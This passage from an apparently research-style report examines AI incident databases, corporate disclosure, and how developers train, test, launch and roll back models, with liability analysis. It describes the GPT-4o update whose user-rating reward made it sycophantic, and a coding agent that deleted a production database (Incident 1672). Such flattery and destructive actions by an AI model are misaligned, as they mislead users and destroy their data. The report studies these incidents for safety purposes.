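A stricter study also suggests that companies were writing more about AI risk in general without mentioning more individual incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched for 307 AIID incidents in the filings that the 21 companies involved made in the 12 months after each incident. The filings mentioned four of the incidents themselves (1.3%) and a related legal consequence for three more. For another 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about the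 technology or the harm, but they covered both for only 84 of those. The rate of specific disclosure did not trend upward between 2019 and 2026.

The two studies agree closely, but they are not independent. Both draw on AIID, and a large share of the incidents in each involve Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. Chincholikar and Chawla did check for missed disclosures by reading in full every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, and they found none.

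The seven disclosed cases mostly involved large losses or legal trouble. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and resell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. These companies made major changes, but Zillow would have known about its losses without AIID. None of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, or its 57 errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure.

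### What filings leave out

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The 1% figure does not estimate how often companies fix things, because a company can change a product without rewriting the risk factors in its filings, or do the reverse.

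The filings also leave out some of the most important developers, because companies that were private during the study didn't have to submit them. Among the excluded companies, OpenAI had the most incidents in the combined list, more than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next. Five large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. A startup with one product might react far more strongly to an incident than Alphabet does, but these data wouldn't show it.

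Misuse by outsiders, such as deepfake fraud, is also underrepresented. It makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many reports don't name a company that provided or deployed the tool.

### Model cards compared with recorded harms

Model cards are closer to engineering work than securities filings are. A model card is a document, usually written by the developer, that describes what an AI model is for, how it performs and where it is likely to fail. Developers publish them with their models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

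Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section related to risk, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the default template unfilled. The researchers also excluded cards that only pointed to another card, which left 9,668 cards describing an actual risk, about 2% of the total.

They then compared the risks on these cards with 869 incidents from AIID, using the MIT categories for both:

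| Type of risk or harm | Share of risks on model cards | Share of AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The biggest mismatch is in malicious use. Developers wrote mostly about faults they could observe while building and testing a model, and much less about what a fraudster might do with it. Their hints at misuse were sometimes too vague to help. One card for a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which doesn't distinguish deepfake scams from the model's intended use.

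The mismatch does not prove that developers ignored AIID. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while AIID also covers systems such as cars and warehouse robots, and many of its incidents involve commercial products that have never been on Hugging Face. AIID also overrepresents newsworthy failures.

Changes over time are more informative. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%, even as the incident record grew. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones and that their developers reuse the original documentation. The mix of listed risks moved closer to the incident record in some ways. The share of listed risks involving malicious use rose fourfold and the share involving privacy and security rose sixfold, while the share involving misinformation fell by two-thirds, to near its share of incidents.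 But Rao and colleagues think the two increases are probably related to the growing number of models that handle images or other media as well as text. That growth would have happened without any incident database, so the changes are weak evidence that developers consulted one.

### Which incidents draw a public response

In 2023, AIID's editors began tagging reports that contained an official response, meaning a public statement from an organization allegedly responsible for the system. *From Incidents to Insights* found that by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports, which covered 48 of the database's 962 incidents.

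Only five of the 163 tagged reports met AIID's own definition. Some of the others quoted a company's answer to a journalist, which often shifted the blame. For instance, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. Many others recorded what victims, campaigners or lawmakers said.

The five official responses were not very useful either. They include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures of people. The companies promised to learn and improve, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently. As far as Richards and colleagues could tell, no developer or deployer had submitted a response directly to AIID.

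Responses were more common when the developer and deployer were both unknown than when the same company had built and deployed the system. Cases with a single known company made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases in which neither party was known made up 9.4% of incidents and 29% of those with responses. Most of these concerned deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, AIID collected 21 responses as parents, the school, the police and legislators reacted.

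Outside pressure appears to matter more than whether the company is identifiable. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company's own system had harmed its users. In three of these, authorities had invoked existing laws, such as those on trade or data protection. In the other four, the company mostly did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily disable a feature. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

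A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft responded to Tay with a blog post, but it opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organization. This compares only two cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, many victims have little leverage. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents and found that most harmed people other than the system's user. These people usually can't pressure the company by canceling a subscription.

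These tags record only the public statements that contributors happened to find, so a company that quietly fixed its product would appear not to have responded. There is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that asking developers to explain their failures voluntarily has given AIID almost nothing that another developer could use.

### Experiments with incident reports

All the studies described so far observe companies from outside. In a few experiments, researchers instead showed people incident reports and measured the effects.

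*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that appears beside the window where someone writes instructions for a language model. The tool shows news reports of related incidents, along with possible harms suggested by another language model. The participants were 42 Google employees, including engineers and product managers, who first listed the harms that an email summarizer might cause. Each was then randomly assigned to work with the full tool, a simpler version or a conventional written guide. Finally, everyone listed harms for an article summarizer without help.

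On average, people who used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms than they had at the start, and those who used the simpler version listed 3 more. Those who used the written guide listed almost no more than before. Raters judged the new harms about as likely and severe as the earlier ones, but these ratings are weak evidence because the raters agreed so little with each other.

The experiment gives some evidence that incident reports help people think of harms, but it can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the AI-generated suggestions. Some participants also overlooked relevant reports. While working on a system for detecting toxic text, some saw a report about bias in tools that detect emotion in text and immediately recognized the same danger in their own project, but others passed over it.

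Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, came closer to testing a decision. Their system uses a language model to write a risk report for an AI model, drawing on 649 AIID incidents and the risk sections of 2,672 model cards. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a task in the media industry. Participants chose more carefully with these reports than with ordinary model cards, and gave better reasons for their choices.

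That is encouraging, since many companies have to choose a model. But the participants were completing a research exercise, with no launch date or budget at stake. The reports also differed from ordinary model cards in several ways, including clearer formatting and suggested remedies, so the incidents may have contributed little to the result.

*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) surveyed one university class before and after an exercise using the database. Students found incidents they had never heard of, and the exercise may have shifted their thinking toward safety and accountability, but the study didn't follow them into jobs.

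No published study appears to have directly tested whether using an incident database changed how a company trained or released a model. The experiments show that incident reports, at least as part of a larger package, can change what people write down in an hour or so. It is unknown whether that effect persists when people are working to a launch schedule.

### How to test the effect directly

A randomized trial could answer the question without access to companies' internal records. For each suitable new entry, researchers would identify a similar product from a company that had no part in the incident. They would choose half the entries at random and send each one to the team responsible for the matched product, with a short explanation of why it might apply. The other entries would only appear in the database. Six months later, testers who didn't know which teams had received an entry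 would check whether each product still had the weakness. For coding agents, testers could use the test with a mislabeled dummy database.

This design accounts for companies hearing about incidents from many sources. News coverage, lawsuits and conversations between engineers would affect both groups about equally, so a difference between them would be due to sending the entry. Every entry would stay public, so the study would withhold nothing from either group. However, it would measure a more active database than the present one, and a null result could mean that nobody read the messages. Asking some of the teams to log who read the entry and what they decided would help show whether the messages went unread or were read without changing anything.

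The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of products would lose the weakness within six months anyway. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the researchers would need about 200 products in each group to detect an increase to 20%, and nearly 700 in each to detect an increase to 15%. AIID recently added about 50 entries a month, so even if every entry were suitable, the smaller trial would take eight months to assemble and the larger one more than two years. Many would not be suitable, because they concern scams with no identifiable product. Researchers could save time by using older entries, but developers have had longer to hear about those incidents. Researchers could also save time by matching several products to each entry, but the results for those products would not be fully independent.

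The trial should not measure its success by the number of later AIID entries. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the six months before and after several events in the self-driving industry, including the suspension of Cruise's operations in October 2023. Californian records show that Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero afterwards, but the risk measured from AIID rose because the suspension itself attracted so much news coverage.

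## Where developers make decisions and what evidence reaches them

A trial that sends database entries to product teams also has to send them at the right time. A team still collecting training data can do much more with an entry about a biased hiring model than a team that launches tomorrow. Developers make the decisions that shape a model in a rough order, and different evidence reaches them at each stage.

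### From training data to rollback

Developers begin by choosing training data. The largest companies train a model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as ideal answers. Many other developers start from someone else's trained model and choose only the fine-tuning data. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* reports interviews with 16 people who build software this way, and a survey of 86. They evaluate data mostly by reading its documentation or going through a random sample by hand. Database entries written by outsiders add little evidence here, because outsiders rarely see the data. The researchers also labeled 874 AIID incidents and linked 7.6% to fine-tuning data and only 0.5% to the original training data.

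Developers next design the rewards for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several scores, called reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers decide how much weight to give each signal, mostly based on experiments and user ratings. They could add a new penalty in response to an incident entry, but only if the entry describes the bad behavior precisely enough to score.

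Developers also have to decide what to test. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested their models for failures, and 10 assembled data to do so. Some took existing test sets from GitHub, and one team had a language model write questions. Another interviewee admitted testing only for problems they had already seen, not for unexpected ones. An incident tracker may have its best chance of influencing developers at this stage, since they already borrow outside material. But the material they borrow is ready to run, unlike a summary of a news story.

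In early 2025, OpenAI's launch reviewers weighed automated test results, the impressions of expert staff who had spent time with the model, and the results of an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, the company also used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only some of this evidence could stop a launch. The tests that could do so mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. An incident that inspires a new test will therefore have little effect if nobody has to act on a bad result.

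After release, the main evidence comes from monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower systems that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Complaints and press reports reveal some of the problems that monitoring misses. Smaller developers often do less. In the survey, collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice covered, and 12.8% of respondents never did it.

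A large developer's logs contain far more incidents than any tracker. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries from 2025 on chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million US conversations that year. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 40,000 such conversations. An outside entry is more useful as a guide to what a company should search for in data it already holds.

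The last decision is whether to withdraw a release. The evidence comes from the same monitoring, but staff have less time to interpret it, and they need an older version they are willing to restore. A tracker compiled from news reports will usually record the problem too late to help, except at another company with a similar product.

One entry could matter at any of these stages. In AIID's Incident 1672, a coding agent emptied Bruno Lemos's production database because the address for the test database pointed to the live one. Another developer could respond in several ways:

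| Decision | A possible response to Incident 1672 |
|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples in which an agent checks where an address leads before deleting anything |
| Reward design | Penalize destructive commands on targets the agent has not checked |
| Test suite | Give the agent a "test" address that leads to a dummy production database |
| Launch review | Refuse to launch an agent that fails this test too often |
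| Monitoring | Search logs for agents that empty tables in live databases |
| Rollback | Set a number of such deletions at which the agent loses its permission to delete |

The responses in the lower half of the table require someone with the authority to delay or withdraw a product, and outsiders can provide information more easily than they can provide that authority.

### How OpenAI launched and withdrew a flattering model

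OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is unusually well documented. The company published two explanations, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The first warning came from outside OpenAI in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked senior staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this put the new behavior "on our radar". The emails concerned the kind of behavior that the April update, which OpenAI had not yet released, would make worse.

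Engineers working on that update had meanwhile added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so training on their ratings can produce a model that agrees too much.

The engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

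HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff named the problem on Slack and not in their test reports. The difference matters because a reviewer can set aside vague unease more easily than a specific warning.

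OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although it knew about the problem. The Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI's reviewers weighed good test scores and happy users against some colleagues' impressions, and chose to launch.

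The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

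The reversal was incomplete, because it restored a version from late March. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, described that version as having "more balanced behavior", but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included that one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

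OpenAI then announced changes to its launch rules. Reviewers would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when they could not measure these problems well and the A/B test looked good. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the process, that volunteers would give some models an extra round of testing, and that it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

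It is hard to tell from outside how well OpenAI has kept these commitments. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating when it came out that August. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These improvements may not be due to the April episode, because OpenAI had also been receiving reports of users in crisis and had reason to make GPT-5 safer anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe any later launch that OpenAI blocked under the new rules. They report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The A/B results that had favored HH included a similar measure.

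Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention an incident database at any stage. A database could hardly have sped up the withdrawal, since complaints reached OpenAI within hours. Before the launch, its value would have depended on timing. An entry about an earlier flattering chatbot might have prompted the people designing tests in 2024 to write the missing test. If the entry had first reached reviewers in April, it would have been one more qualitative concern to weigh against favorable numbers.

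The case is also evidence against the idea that companies repeat failures mainly because they don't know about them. As early as 2020, OpenAI employees were debating the risks to emotionally vulnerable people who used Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, said that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But when ChatGPT's users began to have disturbing conversations in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of self-harm or distress. The company has since added searches for suicide and self-harm.

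### Putting incidents in front of the person deciding

Most attempts to deliver incidents to decision makers sensibly assume that busy people won't go looking for them. *Farsight*, the tool that Google employees tried in the experiment described earlier, chooses incidents by their similarity to the prompt a developer is writing. It converts the prompt and more than 3,000 AIID news reports into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how close the prompt's embedding is to each report's. A warning symbol shows how many reports are moderately or remotely similar, and clicking on it opens a list of up to 30 headlines.

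The researchers first discussed the design with 10 Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms when writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One software engineer used compliance checklists only when required to. The participants also rated 15 possible features from 1 to 5. AI-generated use cases averaged 4.1 and related incidents 3.3. The latest incidents averaged 2.4, the lowest score, below an animated assistant modeled on Microsoft's Clippy.

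Incidents did no better in the main study of 42 people. Several participants who compared the tools found the incident list less useful than the other features because the stories weren't very relevant to their prompts and took time to read. For a math tutor prompt, for instance, the tool showed general articles about chatbots making things up. Farsight's examples used PaLM 2, a Google model now long out of date, so a newer model would probably find better matches. Better matching would not solve another complaint, that the tool showed people problems without telling them what to do. One participant warned that people have an "empathy quota", and that using it up on harms they can't address might displace more useful work.

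Some participants thought of remedies on their own. They suggested letting people appeal when a toxicity filter removed their posts, or having a human review its decisions, and one said they would reconsider whether to build the feature at all. These are the study's most encouraging results for anyone who hopes to change products. But the researchers had assigned the features as exercises, so the participants had no product of their own to change, and the only follow-up test came immediately after they used the tool.

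*Farsight* compares a prompt with news stories about failures, which is awkward because a prompt describes what a system is for. The Trustible matching system that Kornilova and colleagues describe instead compares one statement of purpose with another. For each incident, its language model writes the statement of purpose that somebody might plausibly have written before the system involved went into use.

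Matching by vendor or model name would be simpler, but Kornilova and colleagues explain that it would both return irrelevant incidents and miss relevant ones, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses and a relevant incident may involve a different model. AIID took the simpler approach in 2022, when it added pages that group incidents by organization. Schwartz (2022), in *User Story Spotlights*, describes the intended reader as someone who wants to see their own organization's incidents and develop a program to mitigate the effects. These pages might help a large company whose teams don't talk to each other, but they mostly show companies events they already know about.

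Matching by purpose still has limits. The language model can misstate what a system was for, clients may keep important details of their projects confidential, and the database has so many gaps that finding no match doesn't mean a project is safe. Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often reviewers find a match relevant. This would be fairly easy to measure, and without it nobody can tell whether the method solves the relevance problem that Farsight's users complained about.

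All these tools reach people who are building something with an existing model or approving its use. That is a reasonable choice, since there are many of them and they often lack safety specialists. But they see the incidents only after another company has settled the model's training data and rewards. In the GPT-4o case, the most important decisions were about rewards and launch tests, and these tools would not have reached the people who made them.

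### Teaching future developers

A slower approach is to reach developers before they have a job. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes an 80-minute class at Carnegie Mellon University in which each student browsed ten incidents in the database and examined one closely. Teams of four then found an incident missing from the database and submitted it. Of the 36 students who filled in a questionnaire before or after the class, 30 filled in both.

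Two-thirds of the students said the exercise made them more motivated to take the course, which was about AI's effects on society. The rest reported no change, mostly because they were already highly motivated. The students shifted toward safety and accountability and away from fairness, privacy and transparency. Most said they would use AIID occasionally or frequently in future, though nobody checked whether they did.

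The researchers are cautious about their results because they had no control group and two of the three taught the course, so students may have felt obliged to be positive. They also suspect that students' priorities shifted because the database contains so many reports of incidents such as self-driving car accidents. If so, the awareness students gained partly reflected what journalists cover. A future engineer could become more worried about crashes and less worried about privacy simply because privacy violations get less news coverage.

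### Whether developers look for incidents themselves

The interviews in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* give some idea of what developers do without a special tool or a teacher. The researchers sorted the interviewees' safety practices into five groups, including testing, technical safeguards and consulting experts. Looking up past incidents was not one of them. Interviewees did rely on other outside sources, such as research papers, benchmarks and a supplier's reputation. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

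This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that developers never consult trackers. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the survey of 86 covered only practices that came up often in the interviews, so it could not detect rarer ones. The study also left out fields like aviation and medicine, where the law requires formal safety engineering and people may be more used to studying accidents.

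More than 80% of the survey's respondents rated both malicious and irresponsible use of their software as very or extremely important to prevent. Yet they tested for misuse less often than for bad model behavior, and the interviews showed that developers often did little about risks when planning a project or choosing a model. More than four in five agreed that a shortage of staff made the work harder, and a similar share said the same about a lack of good benchmarks. An incident database that came with tests could help a little with the lack of benchmarks, but it can't fix the staff shortage.

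Safety specialists are more enthusiastic. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 of them and gave a questionnaire to 44, of whom 29 had also been interviewed. The questions concerned the researchers' own method for estimating whether a type of harm is becoming more common. Eighty percent said they would apply it, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the work was sound. Those answers don't commit them to anything, and many of the respondents don't build AI systems. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that more people want finished analysis than want to work through the incidents themselves.

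### Risk catalogs inside companies

A company could use a risk catalog when updating its risk register, an internal list of what might go wrong, who is responsible for each item and what they are doing about it. Someone comparing the register with the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains might notice, for example, that the register has nothing on users' emotional dependence. A catalog can cover harms that incident trackers miss because no event has made the news.

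*Farsight* includes a small test of such a list. For comparison, the researchers used a written guide that combined a Microsoft procedure for anticipating harms with a published list of 20 types of harm. Many users described the list as a mental checklist that gave them words for what they were looking for, and some began to think more about underrepresented groups. But the guide did not help people list more harms on their own afterwards, and the researchers suspect that it was tiring to use. The test covered a single session with one guide, and a company that updates its register every quarter might get more out of the same list.

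Developers seem to want more specific information about risks. Rao and colleagues designed their RiskRAG reports with 16 developers, whose requirements included risks that were particular to the model, ranked by priority, connected to real uses and paired with practical remedies. A general catalog meets few of these requirements. In a preliminary study, 50 developers preferred the resulting reports to standard model cards.

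None of these studies measured how many companies use a catalog in their registers or tests, and a simple count could mislead. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the model cards that mention risks copied the text from a small set of other cards. A company could copy a catalog into its register just as easily. OpenAI's Model Spec already listed sycophancy as something to avoid when the company launched HH, but the company had no launch test for it. A register would be more convincing evidence of uptake if it linked a catalog entry to a test, the latest result and the name of someone who can delay a launch because of that result.

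## How liability and cost shape what companies record, share and fix

A risk register that links each danger to a test result and a named decision maker would help a company's engineers. It would also help anyone suing the company, because it would show what the company knew and who decided to launch anyway. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial through a process called discovery, so a jury may see anything a company writes about its own failures.

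### Why the companies that know most may write least

McGregor, AIID's founder, argued in June 2026 that legal discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other, helps explain why companies don't share incident data. Someone who sues over a wrongful injury under tort law has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes one. Engineers would learn most from a frank account of what went wrong and why, but the same account would help a plaintiff's lawyer. Developers have the logs and expertise to write such an account, so they also have the most to lose by writing it.

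The hoped-for exchange of incident data has not happened in eight years, and McGregor thinks the effort is "likely at an impasse". Legal risk has grown in the meantime. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, when about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

AIID had already tried a gentler incentive. In December 2022 it added a form where companies could give their own account of an incident. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, promised that the site would praise companies that used it, but praise from a small nonprofit is worth very little compared with a jury award. *From Incidents to Insights* later found no sign that any developer or deployer had used the form.

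McGregor's explanation is plausible, but it rests on legal reasoning and many conversations, and nobody has measured how often fear of a lawsuit stops an AI company from writing something down. Companies might also keep quiet to protect their reputations or trade secrets. Some do publish damaging accounts, as OpenAI did twice about a GPT-4o update that flattered users. But such admissions can be used in lawsuits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 and cited its own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face.

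Some supporters of reporting think it could reduce a company's legal risk. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* describes their argument that a company can show reasonable care by taking part in shared monitoring and improving its systems in response. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. But the whole industry would benefit from better statistics, while a company that writes an incriminating document bears the legal risk alone. A record also shows care only if the company acted on it, and a written description of a fault that nobody fixed could leave the company worse off than having no record.

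### When lawyers run the investigation

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. McGregor is working with Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, on how to do this.

For example, in AIID's Incident 1672, a mislabeled database address caused data to be deleted. The lawyers could give engineers a requirement that agents check such addresses, along with a test, so the engineers would know what to build. Neither document would need to mention the customer, the lost data or any earlier complaints, so a plaintiff's lawyer would find little of use in them.

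Lawyers who hide an incident from plaintiffs may also hide it from engineers. There is good evidence about this from cybersecurity, where American companies routinely have lawyers direct the response to a data breach. The companies hope to use attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts.

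For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because if a report lists nine fixes and the company makes only three, a victim of a later breach can cite the other six against it.

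These habits made it harder for companies to learn. Some lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but an investigator pointed out that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Without a written recommendation, IT staff also found it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when a company's security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be documented least.

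A 2020 court ruling made lawyers more cautious. After thieves stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant. The court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank had not shown that it would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. The judge also noted that technical staff had received the report.

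Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) warns companies that courts are less likely to protect a report that recommends fixes or circulates widely among technical teams. Those are among the things that make a report most useful for improving a product.

Similar advice now covers the AI tools that people use to analyze incidents. RadarFirst (2026), a software vendor, tells incident teams to assume that a court may demand their exchanges with these tools, to work under a lawyer's direction and to limit how long they keep the data. That may be prudent, but an investigator who returns to an incident a year later could find that the analysis had been deleted.

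All this is a serious but not decisive problem for McGregor's remedy. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' general counsels, and in-house lawyers may know the product better and care more about preventing the next failure. But Debevoise advises that courts are more likely to protect an investigation when outside lawyers commission it.

Schwarcz and colleagues also found that fear of legal discovery did little to discourage security work before a breach, even though courts rarely protect that work from disclosure. Most interviewees thought the benefits far outweighed the legal risk, although some lawyers toned down alarming assessments. This suggests that AI developers could include the lessons of past incidents in ordinary launch tests, which have an obvious purpose apart from any lawsuit.

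A company could then keep its legal investigation separate. After a breach at Target, a court protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure, partly because a different team had carried out an ordinary investigation in parallel. But the two must actually be separate. In another case, the lawyers' vendor did most of the work and the court ordered disclosure. Two investigations also cost more than one, and most of the lawyers interviewed said companies rarely ran them.

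Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law to protect incident-response documents whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write freely, and victims would still have evidence to use in court. Aviation similarly gives pilots limited immunity when they report their own mistakes. Existing US law protects companies that share certain cybersecurity information with the government, but it does little to encourage them to write thorough reports. That protection was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress acted, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

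### When a fix pays for itself

A company may have an excellent record of a fault and still choose to live with it. In a simple model, a company that cares only about its own expected costs will fix a fault when:

**(fall in probability) × (harm) × (share of harm it bears) > cost of the fix**

The share is the part of the loss that comes back to the company, for example through damages, fines or lost customers.

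In a hypothetical case, a coding agent has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in harm over the next year, and a $300,000 fix would cut that chance to 4%. The fix would prevent an expected $600,000 in harm, so it is worth making from society's point of view.

If the company bears 20% of the harm, it gains only $120,000 from the fix and doesn't make it. If it bears 60%, it gains $360,000 and makes the fix. The break-even share is 50%, where the gain equals the fix's $300,000 cost.

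Now suppose the company bears 60% but wrongly believes that the chance of harm is 7%. It expects the fix to reduce that chance by three percentage points, for a gain of $180,000, so it doesn't make the fix. If it reads a database entry about another company's agent and concludes that the true figure is 10%, it does.

| Share of harm the company bears | Chance of harm it believes in | Expected gain from the fix | Decision |
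|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | $60,000 | Leave the fault |
| 20% | 10% | $120,000 | Leave the fault |
| 60% | 7% | $180,000 | Leave the fault |
| 60% | 10% | $360,000 | Fix it |

Correcting the company's belief changes its decision only when it bears the higher share of the cost. Information about the size of a risk can be enough by itself when a company would want to fix the fault if it understood it. Deleted databases are a promising case because the victims are often paying customers who can switch to a competitor. Damage to the news ecosystem is much less promising because the developer bears little of the cost. This difference may also partly explain why companies disclose system failures much more often than social harms.

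An entry could also help by making the fix cheaper. If it described a tested remedy that other companies could copy for $100,000, even a company bearing 20% of the harm would save money by copying it. This is a good reason for databases to record what companies changed after an incident, which AIID's summaries often omit.

The model also gives a dollar value for the problem McGregor describes. For the company bearing 60%, learning the true probability is worth $60,000, which is the $360,000 gain minus the cost of the fix. If an internal investigation would reveal that probability but the written report would add $100,000 to the company's expected legal costs, the company would be better off not investigating, even though the fix would save society $300,000 more than it costs. Greater liability can therefore discourage a company from looking for faults, even as it makes the company more willing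 to fix those it already knows about.

A company could learn the same things from a public entry about someone else's incident as from an internal investigation, without having to write anything incriminating. Outside databases may therefore be most useful where companies are afraid to investigate themselves. They wouldn't remove the legal risk entirely, since a plaintiff could argue that the company should have known about the entry.

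In practice, nobody knows these probabilities to within a few percentage points, and staff may insist on a fix simply because they think it is right. The cost of a fix may also be mostly lost business, for example if a safer chatbot attracts fewer users.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and minors

A lawsuit can raise the share of harm that a company expects to bear, and executives find it hard to ignore. Lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots preceded some of the largest product changes in this field.

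Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company introduced changes the same day to block sexual conversations with minors, according to *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (eWeek). When it faced a second lawsuit that December, it was adding reminders that chatbots aren't real and working on parental controls, according to *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (Axios, 2024).

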